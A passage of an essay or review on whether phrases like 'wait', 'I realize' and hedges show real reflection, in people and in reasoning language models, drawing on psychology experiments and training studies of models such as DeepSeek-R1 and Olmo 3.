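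They acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the factor they manipulated was often only one cause among several. A shopper who denied the effect of position may also have wanted to avoid looking silly. But the stockings were identical, so no difference in quality could have justified the choice.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defend a different kind of report. They ask people to think aloud, saying whatever is in their attention while they work on a problem. On their account, someone who is adding numbers in her head and says "carry the two" is just voicing a thought she already has. If the thought is a picture, she must first put it into words, which takes extra work but need not change the thought. If she is asked for her reasons or motives, however, she may never have attended to them, and then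 she has to work out an answer, like the shoppers.

Thinking aloud has a good record in simple sorting tasks. The psychologists William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had claimed that people's stated rules came apart from what they did. In one condition, their subjects put illustrated cards in the right one of two piles on 71.8% of trials but stated a correct rule on only 48.4%. It looked as though they knew more than they could say. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell pointed out that someone who is guessing between two piles will be right half the time. If k is the share of trials on which people really knew the answer, then

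k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718

which gives k = 0.436. That is slightly less than the share of trials on which they stated a correct rule, so nothing remains for hidden knowledge to explain. In their own repeat of the experiment, Dulany and O'Connell found that people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon argue that the two sets of findings are compatible. The shoppers could not have remembered the effect of position, because they saw the stockings in only one order and would have had to compare their choice with choices they never made. Other studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked people about their motives, often after a delay, with questions that anyone could answer from general knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking.

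The dispute over what people can observe in their own minds is therefore about the causes of their thoughts and choices, rather than thoughts they report as they happen. There is good evidence that reports like "I'm trying the left pile first" are accurate. But when someone says "I preferred that pair because of the weave", they are offering a theory about a cause, and they may know no better than a stranger whether it is right. This problem doesn't arise when "because" introduces a reason that anyone can check, as in arithmetic.

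Transcripts of people thinking aloud also have gaps, because people stop describing steps that practice has made automatic and tend to fall silent when a task becomes hard. A transcript is therefore better evidence that a person considered something than that they did not.

Detail makes a report more convincing. Ericsson and Simon imagine asking someone whether she solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. A "yes" shows little, because she could say it without consulting her memory. If she immediately names goals that fit the problem and the moves she made, it is much harder to explain her answer unless she remembers them. "I thought about this carefully" also shows little, because a person can say it without having thought carefully.

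### Second thoughts on trick questions

Some puzzles seem made for observing reflection because they have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. This question is part of the cognitive reflection test, and psychologists have often assumed that anyone who gets it right must have stopped, noticed the tempting answer and rejected it.

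Szaszi, Szollosi and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test revisited*, checked that assumption by having people solve the test aloud. For 77% of correct answers, the person began with that answer or with a line of thought that led to it. Visible recovery from a wrong start can therefore account for at most 23% of correct answers. Of those who answered incorrectly, 39% did reflect on their first response. The researchers consider a lack of relevant knowledge a prominent cause of errors. For example, a person who doesn't know how to set up the equation can doubt "10 cents" for a long time without reaching the correct answer of 5 cents.

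*Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used ten verbal puzzles that need little arithmetic. In one, you pass the person in second place in a race and have to say what place you are now in. The correct answer is second, though first is tempting. In the first study, 47 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, and in the second, 102 people recorded themselves online.

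| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with reflection | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Tempting wrong answers with reflection | 28.5% | 24.2% |

One person in the first study said "1st obviously. No actually … 2nd", which is what the traditional account of the test predicts. Another said "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st". This person hesitated and may have reconsidered, but kept the same answer.

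In both studies, reflection was about 2.8 times as common among correct answers as among the tempting wrong ones. This likelihood ratio makes reflection fairly useful evidence that an answer is correct. If half of a group's answers were correct and half were the tempting wrong ones, hearing reflection would raise the probability of a correct answer from 50% to about 74%.

The 70 or 80% figure doesn't show how many correct answers followed a change of mind, because the raters looked both for people reconsidering their first response and for people voicing a reason for or against any response. Someone who said "you take over second place, so second" gave a reason without reconsidering. Byrd and colleagues also asked after each puzzle whether the tempting answer had crossed the person's mind, and people who reached the correct answer were very unlikely to say that it had. Much of the reflection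 in correct answers was therefore probably reasoning that went the right way from the start.

This may explain part of the gap between the two papers. Szaszi and colleagues' 77% includes people who worked towards the correct answer step by step, and some of them may have deliberated thoroughly. Byrd and colleagues defined reflection more broadly, so they could count this kind of thinking. The puzzles also differed, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Either way, a solution without a "wait" or a "no, actually" may still come from careful thought.

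The ratings have weaknesses. In the first study, the three raters agreed only moderately, and in the second, one of the researchers did all the rating alone. Participants also mentioned having seen at least one of the puzzles before in about 27% of the recordings in the first study and 17% in the second, and these participants did much better. Someone who remembers the trick can say "second" at once, or explain the reason fluently without having to work it out.

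The raters also judged reflection from the recordings alone, so the studies show that reflective talk goes with correct answers, but they can't show that the talk matched the thinking. Reassuringly, people who were told to think aloud in the first study solved the puzzles about as well as people who worked silently.

On these questions, hesitation means the opposite of what it means in a witness. Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues (2017) report in *Thinking fast, thinking badly* that wrong answers to the cognitive reflection test come faster than correct ones, whereas in the 2019 eyewitness study the correct answers came faster. A long pause before "his jacket was green" suggests a weak memory, but one before "second place" may mean that the person is working through a question designed to make the wrong answer easy. A listener who doesn't know what kind of question was asked can't tell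 from a pause whether to trust the answer more or less.

### "I realize" and the feeling of insight

People use "I realize" in several ways. "I realize you're busy" is a courtesy and doesn't imply that the writer has discovered anything. Someone who writes "I've just realized that the door opens inwards" is reporting a new idea, which often comes with a feeling of certainty. Experiments on insight can test whether ideas that come with this feeling tend to be true.

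*Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Carola Salvi and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments using several kinds of word and picture puzzles. After each solution, people said whether it had come suddenly or step by step. In all four experiments, the sudden solutions were correct more often on average. The researchers suggest that a sudden solution reaches awareness only when it is complete, while someone working step by step can run short of time and offer a half-finished guess. If so, step-by-step solutions do worse partly because they include more guesses.

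But the feeling can also make an unrelated idea seem true. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, asked 300 people to judge whether statements were true. Some statements came with an anagram to solve. Participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was strongest, at 0.63 standard deviations, when the solution came with an "aha" feeling. Some of the satisfaction of solving the anagram carried over to the statement, so someone in that state could sincerely write "I realize that this is true" about a claim they had not checked.

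A sincere "I realize" can also leave out what produced the idea. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me" and "I just realized the cord would swing".

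Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a second hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had established was no help. Everyone who saw this useless hint before the real one credited it and denied that the real one had played any part. "I just realized the cord would swing" accurately described the idea, which was correct, but left out the most important event that led to it, seeing the cord move.

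None of these experiments counted how often "realize" appears in ordinary writing, where the courteous use is common and writers can revise. They support only the conclusion that when people use the word to report a feeling of insight into a puzzle they have just solved, it is some evidence that the solution is right.

### Complex language for an audience

Politicians choose their words for listeners, which makes their speeches a harder test. Since the 1970s, psychologists have scored political texts for *integrative complexity*. A text scores low if it presents an issue from one side only, as in "This tax is theft". It scores higher if it recognises several legitimate perspectives, and highest if it also explains how they relate, for example by saying when the tax's benefit to schools should outweigh its cost to small firms.

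Such scores may not measure how complex a leader's thinking is. Philip Tetlock's *Pre- to Postelection Shifts in Presidential Rhetoric* (1981) found that twentieth-century American presidents made simpler policy statements before they were elected than afterwards. Tetlock compared two explanations. Candidates might think about policy in simple terms and learn its complications in office. Or they might understand the complications all along, but simplify their message to win votes and add qualifications once they had unpopular decisions to defend.

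Tetlock found that the complexity of presidents' statements jumped soon after the inauguration, did not keep rising with time in office, and fell again in years when a president was running for re-election. If presidents were learning on the job, complexity should rise gradually. They are also unlikely to lose what they have learned in re-election years, so the pattern fits a change in what they want the audience to hear.

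The speeches don't settle the matter completely. A campaign is exhausting, and a tired candidate may really think in simpler terms. The speeches also reflect the thinking of speechwriters, who may change when a campaign becomes an administration. Another of Tetlock's experiments suggests that an audience can affect how people think as well as how they present themselves. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), people who expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know had more complex thoughts on the issue. Those who knew the other person's views tended to shift towards them instead. In *Impression Management Versus Intrapsychic Explanations in Social Psychology* (1985), Tetlock and Antony Manstead questioned whether the two kinds of explanation can be cleanly separated.

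Even so, the presidents show that the complexity of a speech is weak evidence of the thinking behind it. Someone who has thought hard about the issue and the voters may give a simple campaign speech, while someone who settled the question years ago may fill a speech with "on the other hand" because they now need to placate both sides.

### By-products and conventions

Witnesses' hedges are informative because trouble remembering makes them more likely. Politicians' qualifications are weaker evidence of thought because an audience can encourage or discourage them whatever the speaker has been thinking. Letter writers use the courteous "I realize" because such phrases are customary in polite letters. When convention or an audience prompts a marker, it will appear about as often without the mental process it suggests as with it, so its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

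A marker doesn't have to be an involuntary slip to be informative. "I think" is a conventional English phrase, and whether it is informative depends on why the speaker uses it at that particular point. If a consulting firm requires "in our view" before every recommendation, the phrase is as uninformative as "realize" was from the columnist who used it in every column. The phrase becomes useful if a consultant adds it only where the data are thin.

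Hedges and reports of thinking can be informative even when people choose them with an audience in mind. A witness who knows that the court will punish overconfidence has a reason to hedge exactly where her memory is weak, so her hedges can show which memories are less reliable. If she instead learned that juries like modest witnesses, she might hedge everywhere, and her hedges would no longer distinguish her good memories from her bad ones.

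A by-product is mainly evidence of whatever directly produced it. Pauses and hedges can show that an answer took effort, but whether effortful answers are more likely to be wrong depends on the task, as the witnesses and the trick questions show. The "aha" feeling shows that a person has worked something out, though it may be only an anagram.

If a junior doctor has been trained to say "let me think about that" before she answers a patient, the phrase alone gives the patient little reason to believe she is thinking. An unplanned pause partway through her answer suggests she has found something difficult. If she then says she had suspected an infection, but the normal blood count makes it less likely, the patient has heard one of the things she weighed and can ask another doctor whether that reasoning makes sense.

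## How language models come to write these words

Language models that write "wait" learned to do so from others, just as a junior doctor learns to say "let me think about that". Many people suspect that models picked up the signs of thinking from human text without learning to think.

### The imitation argument

Richardson and colleagues set out the general form of this argument. Finished papers, published code and edited images preserve the results of people's work, but people rarely record the failed attempts, abandoned approaches and objections that came before. A model trained on the results learns to produce more of them, and adding more of the same data doesn't help, because it leaves out the same things. They use the term "process gap" for the difference between producing the outputs of thinking and carrying out the process.

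The way a base model is trained adds to the suspicion. At each position in a text, the model pays a penalty of

−log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "That makes 21. Wait, that's wrong." A model that gave "Wait" a probability of 0.01 pays 4.6, and one that gave it 0.5 pays 0.7. Nothing else about the model affects the penalty. A model that noticed the mistake in the sum and a model that has only learned that "Wait" often follows a short sentence with a number in it pay the same if they arrive at the same probability.

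However, noticing mistakes would help a model assign better probabilities. Imagine a collection of texts in which one sum in ten is wrong, and "wait" follows 40% of the wrong sums but only 2% of the right ones. A model that can't tell right sums from wrong ones does best by giving "wait" a probability of 5.8% after every sum, and its average penalty is about 0.22. A model that can tell them apart gives "wait" 40% after wrong sums and 2% after right ones, which lowers the average penalty to about 0.16. Training to predict text therefore favours checking sums, provided that the people who wrote the texts used "wait" when something was wrong, and predicting the word well may require some ability to notice mistakes.

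Richardson and colleagues think that reasoning models really do try out solutions in their written reasoning when a task is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, and only appear to do so on easier tasks.

### Self-correction as a figure of speech

Not all self-corrections in human texts are sincere. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) traces self-correction to classical rhetoric, where it was a recognised device called *correctio* in Latin and *epanorthosis* in Greek. Cicero used it in a speech to the Roman Senate against the conspirator Catiline: "this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." He had planned to replace the weaker statement with the stronger one.

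The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian described how speakers pretend to regret or reconsider something they have just said. He explained that such devices make a speech sound simple and unprepared, so the speaker seems less calculating to the judge. An orator could therefore learn to correct himself in order to be believed, and a model trained on his speeches would be copying staged self-corrections.

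Boggia also counted the "not X, but Y" family of corrections in human texts and in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's model Claude. The models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for human orators, and 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. This would fit models correcting themselves more often than people do for effect, and less often out of care. But neither difference would be statistically significant after adjusting for comparisons across seven genres, and the human speeches were mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The count also didn't include "wait".

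### The "aha moment" and the replies to it

A 2025 result from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to contradict the imitation argument. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual step of fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required format, but placed no constraints on the content of its reasoning. The model's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

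The model's answers grew longer and contained more checking. While solving an equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. Guo and colleagues use the phrase "aha moment" for a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training, which they present as a clear sign that the model was developing by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of their paper, reports that a set of reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, and its use rose sharply after about 8,000 training steps.

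Other developers interpreted similar counts in the same way. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another reinforcement learning method, describes reflection and backtracking that gradually became more frequent during training, and compares this reflection to human cognitive processes. But Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it is premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

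A base model has already read an enormous amount of text, so it may have learned to write reflections from that text rather than discovering them during reinforcement learning. In an early blog post, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to base models from several families, before any reinforcement learning. All except the Llama-3 models already produced phrases such as "check again". In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), they then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had started from. It also wrote reflections, including this one in an answer about Pascal's triangle: "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

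The "awkward silence" illustrates imitation well, because a model has no awkward silences. People who chat online often put such stage directions between asterisks, and the model probably learned to do this from them, along with the "Wait" that follows.

These replies show that reflection of some kind came before reinforcement learning. They are less informative about "wait", which Liu and colleagues left out of their count because they found that it often appeared in answers that contained no reflection. The phrases they kept could also be misleading, so they had another model judge whether each answer really contained reflection. One answer, for example, included "increase k and check again", which is just an instruction to try the next number. Leaving out "wait" makes a big difference to the total. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a list that included the word and found that it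 made up about 97% of the reflections detected in DeepSeek-R1 outputs.

Longer answers may also account for much of the rise in DeepSeek's count of reflective words. Liu and colleagues found that correct answers averaged about 620 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,970 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If an answer becomes eight times as long and the proportion of reflective words stays the same, it will contain eight times as many. According to Kou and colleagues, DeepSeek did not adjust its count for length. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues and DeepSeek used different questions. Steady growth in length also would not explain why "wait" appeared so late.

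Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth in length came from a flaw in GRPO, the training method. GRPO samples several answers to a question and scores each one relative to the others. It then divides each score by the answer's length and applies the result to every token. If two wrong answers both score −1, each token receives −0.002 in a 500-token answer but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token answer. Because GRPO penalizes each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, a model can drift towards writing more when it is wrong, whether or not the extra text helps.

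DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. For DeepSeek-R1, the model released for general use, the developers had people rewrite some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, and then had a language model rewrite more traces to match. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on the results before further reinforcement learning. A sample from a later round of its training data begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and goes on to "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" and "Wait a second".

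According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers made the model's reasoning resemble first-person thought because users find it more engaging. They acknowledge that this may lead to unwarranted trust, and caution that the vivid style of the traces mainly reflects their design choices and should not be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence. A reader who trusts the model because its output includes "Hmm" is therefore responding partly to a style chosen for its effect on readers.

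### Following "wait" through training

To find out whether reinforcement learning can make a model start writing "wait", researchers need to begin with models that don't use the word. Kou and colleagues did this in a study published in October 2026. They recorded how each of 120 models was trained and, for most of them, measured how often "wait" appeared in answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They counted a model as lacking the word if it appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens.

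In eighteen of the comparisons, researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18. Of 14 models made by fine-tuning such a base model on traces, however, 13 wrote the word at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and usually several times that.

The table gives some of the results.

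| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: reinforcement learning from a base | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: reinforcement learning from a base | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B: reinforcement learning from a base | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: fine-tuning on traces | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
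| Olmo 3 7B: training on selected material after pretraining | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B: reinforcement learning from the finished base | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The clearest comparison is between Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, because both come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and they reached almost the same accuracy. The first wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, while the second, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, wrote it more than three times per thousand tokens. This difference reflects the texts each was trained on, so it is not good evidence that the two models reasoned very differently.

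One of the 14 fine-tuned models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was an exception. It wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and more often opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps". Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that models pick up whichever markers appear in the traces they are trained on.

The accuracy gains may overstate how much training improves reasoning. A base model often scores badly because the prompt doesn't suit it, and training fixes that too. On the same 500 problems, Liu and colleagues got scores from 0% to 69% with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by changing the template around the question. In Kou and colleagues' tests, that model started at 16.9%, so much of its rise to 76% may come from learning to answer in the expected way.

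There is good evidence that training can really improve a model without making it write "wait". Liu and colleagues compared Oat-Zero-7B, a model they trained, with its base model under the template that suited the base model best. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.4%. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in the answers they sampled from Oat-Zero-7B.

A model that doesn't write "wait" may still check its work. In Liu and colleagues' count, phrases like "double-check" and "check again" were most frequent in the Qwen2.5 family, which supplied most of the base models that lacked "wait". Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes for "wait" at the start of sentences in three of their own training runs. Almost all the substitutes they found were "however", and none were "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check". Their count would miss a check that begins "Substituting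 x = 3 into the equation", because it contains no marker.

### The exception and the case of Olmo 3

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only one of the 18 cases in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of "wait" above the threshold. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in apparent corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The rate stayed above the threshold under several different sampling settings, ranging from 0.14 to 0.37. After the same training, the larger Qwen3-14B base model wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, just under the threshold.

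Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in the smaller base model, whose developers had increased the share of reasoning material and synthetic text in its pretraining. It isn't known whether that material included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model happens to write. If answers average 800 tokens, a word that occurs once in 434,190 tokens turns up in about one answer in 540. A training run that samples tens of thousands of answers would produce the word dozens of times, and some of those answers would earn a reward. So reinforcement learning can make a very rare word common, as in this exception, but it seldom did in these experiments.

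Olmo 3's developers released versions of the model from every stage of training, so we can see in more detail when "wait" became common. Throughout pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After the next stage, mid-training, the rate was 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens, and 89% of these uses came at the start of a sentence. Mid-training was when the developers mixed reasoning traces into the training material.

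The timing strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the traces were the source. Mid-training changed much else at the same time, and no one has repeated it without the traces. Before that stage the model also solved almost none of the problems, so it had little working in which a "wait" could appear. A panel that read samples of the word judged 2 of 27 uses from pretraining to be reflective and 15 of 27 from mid-training, so many uses were still not reflective after the word became common.

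Olmo 3 hardly ever wrote "wait" in its mathematics after training on trillions of tokens of mostly ordinary text, but used it frequently after training on a much smaller amount of material that included reasoning traces. This changes the imitation argument, because the model probably learned the word most directly from text by other models, which had learned it from human text or from still other models. The traces also differ from the finished papers and code that Richardson and colleagues have in mind, because they contain false starts and abandoned approaches, at least on the page. A model trained on them has seen many written examples of trial and error. It may learn from them to carry out trials, or only to write them down.

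### When reinforcement learning multiplies or erases the word

Reinforcement learning can still change how often a model writes "wait" if it already used the word before that training. During the released run on the Olmo 3 base model, the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17, then ended between 12 and 13. In a similar run, the rate for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B rose from 4.95 to 6.62. On easy school problems, Olmo 3's rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10.

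The form of "wait" also changed during reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 wrote 89% of its uses as "Wait," with a comma before this training, and only 38% by the end. Doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common, and sentences beginning with the word shrank from an average of 12 words to 6. Linguists have described similar changes in human languages when an expression becomes very frequent. In a test with planted mistakes, "wait" kept its connection with errors, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would lose this connection, as words often lose their original meaning.

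Some of the growth looks like a malfunction. The figures above come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and lowering it makes likely tokens even likelier. At 0.6, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, or about once every 13 tokens, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit. It seems more plausible that the model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself than that it is reconsidering something that often.

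Not every kind of reinforcement learning made "wait" more common. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with their own recipe, and the rate of "wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting value, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. When reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning on traces, the rate changed little, from 3.9 to 4.5 in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and from 4.5 to 4.2 in a 32-billion-parameter version.

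To make a model write "wait", researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had not used the word, on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in over 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Pressure to be brief is unlikely to explain why the word almost disappeared. Training did favour short answers, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers ran into a limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward. The average answer shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only answers that the model finished. The word again almost disappeared, falling from 7.45 to under 0.01. About a fifth of the answers still reached the longer limit,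 so some pressure to be brief remained.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same solutions with "Next," in place of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning also made "Next," less frequent, but about 12% of its uses remained. With the longer limit, the two copies reached similar accuracy, 68.2% for the one trained on "Wait," and 66.6% for the other.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can remove a "wait" that isn't helping. It is weaker evidence about the word in other models. The seeded solutions were short and correct, and they used "Wait," only to open sentences, where "Next," could replace it every time. "Wait," therefore probably introduced few real corrections, and the model lost little by dropping it. In traces from a strong reasoning model, "wait" may come before a step that does change the answer, in which case reinforcement learning would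 tend to preserve it.

The increases in Olmo 3 and MiMo are equally hard to interpret, because two explanations fit them. The word may have become more common because the checks it introduced led to more correct answers. Or it may have had no effect and become more common only because it appeared in answers that earned a reward.

### What the origin of a word proves

A rising count of "wait" during reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that a model has newly learned to reflect. Developers would also have to report how often the base model used the word and adjust the count for answer length. DeepSeek did neither in its original report, and its base model already wrote some reflections.

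Kou and colleagues' results also show that a model can become much better at mathematics without writing "wait", so the word's absence is poor evidence that a model reasons badly. The results apply only to the word itself, because the method can't detect checks that the model words differently or doesn't write down.

The reinforcement learning runs behind these findings used open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics in English with rewards for final answers. The largest models, and models trained on law or medicine, may behave differently. Most of the comparisons are also observational. Kou and colleagues compared models that other developers had trained, which differ in data and method as well as in whether they use the word. The seeded model is an exception because the researchers controlled both stages of its training.

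It is also getting harder to test whether reinforcement learning would lead a new model to write "wait", because the base model may already do so. All four base models that Kou and colleagues tested from the recent Qwen3.5 family write the word, at rates from about 0.9 to 2 per 1,000 tokens. If developers keep adding reasoning traces to the early stages of training, few new base models will lack it.

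A word learned from others can still be useful. Eyewitnesses learned to say "I think" from other speakers, and the phrase still helps to predict their mistakes. A model could likewise learn "wait" entirely from other models' traces and still write it mainly where something has gone wrong. Boggia also points out that a copied "wait" can influence what the model writes next.

How often a model writes "wait" depends on the traces it was trained on and on its reinforcement learning recipe, which can double the rate or reduce it to zero. So if one model writes the word three times as often as another, that alone is no reason to think it deliberates more. Researchers can learn more by experimenting on a single model, for instance by preventing it from writing the word and checking whether its answers get worse.

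## Whether a written reflection changes the answer

Researchers can get some evidence on whether reflection changes the answer without intervening in a model's trace. A model often states an answer, keeps working and then states an answer again, so researchers can compare the two. In the reply about the seven notebooks, for example, the answer is 20 euros both before and after the announced check.

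### Comparing the answers before and after

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on problems from five mathematics tests. Another language model read every trace line by line and recorded each *candidate answer*, meaning an answer that a line states or leaves only a trivial step away. If a problem asks for the last three digits of a number and a line arrives at 7,000,456, the candidate answer is 456. Four people checked 426 of these extractions and accepted 94%.

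The researchers count the text between two successive candidate answers as a reflection, whatever words it contains. A reflection is *confirmatory* if the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and *corrective* if the answer changes from wrong to right. The rest change a right answer to a wrong one or replace one wrong answer with another. If a model catches a mistake before it first states an answer, this method does not count that as a reflection.

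Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer already given, and for most models under 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of the models also rechecked more on easier tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave almost seven candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest test, and fewer than four on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the hardest.

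### One hundred traces

The figure of under 2%, which makes the reflections look almost useless, depends on what we divide by. The table shows 100 traces modelled on Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy averaged 81.2% for first answers and 84.7% for final ones. The totals follow those averages, but the split within each row is invented.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 80 | 1 | 81 |
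| First answer wrong | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Qwen3-8B went from a wrong first answer to a right final answer in 5 of 100 traces. It gave about 5.4 candidate answers per trace, which makes roughly 440 reflections after the first answers, so only about 1% of the reflections were corrective. But only 19 traces had a wrong first answer to correct, and the model corrected 5 of them, or 26%. The 1% figure is relevant to saving computing time, but the 26% figure is more informative about whether the model was really checking.

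Kang and colleagues don't report how often these models corrected a wrong first answer, but their accuracy scores give a minimum. If accuracy rises by 5 percentage points from the first answer to the last, the model must have corrected at least 5 wrong answers in every 100 traces.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, first answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Wrong first answers repaired, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
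| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 |

On MATH-500, then, the model eventually corrected most of its wrong first answers, though some of these corrections may not be real. About 6% of the extractions were faulty, and if the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the trace will seem to start wrong and then recover. Because only 7.8% of first answers were wrong, a few such mistakes would make a large difference to the correction rate.

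### What models learn from traces full of reflection

Models trained on reflective traces become more accurate, which seems to suggest that they learn to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues tested this with traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They built six training sets with different amounts of rechecking by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth, then having the original model write a conclusion. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

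They fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the most rechecking beat those trained on the least by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later correction for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, later correction contributed more, 1.15 points out of 3.8. The models learned to write thousands of extra tokens rechecking their first answers, but most of the gain came from better first answers. The researchers suggest this is because long traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem, but they did not test that explanation separately.

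Adding examples of successful correction didn't help either. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the share of training problems whose trace included a corrected error, from none to all. After training, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two pairs of models they compared. First answers improved by 7.7 points in one pair and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

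### When the answer last changes

A model may settle on an answer long before it writes one down. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted traces after each sentence and made the model answer at once, as Scalena and colleagues did, and also recorded the answer it gave with no reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Both figures ignore changes that soon reversed.

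The 32% is an average over very different tasks. Qwen3-4B kept its initial answer throughout in 97.7% of questions about which software tool to use and 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 19.4% of mathematics problems with a numerical answer. In about four out of five of those mathematics problems, the answer changed at least once after the model began its working, so the general claim that "models decide early" is misleading for mathematics.

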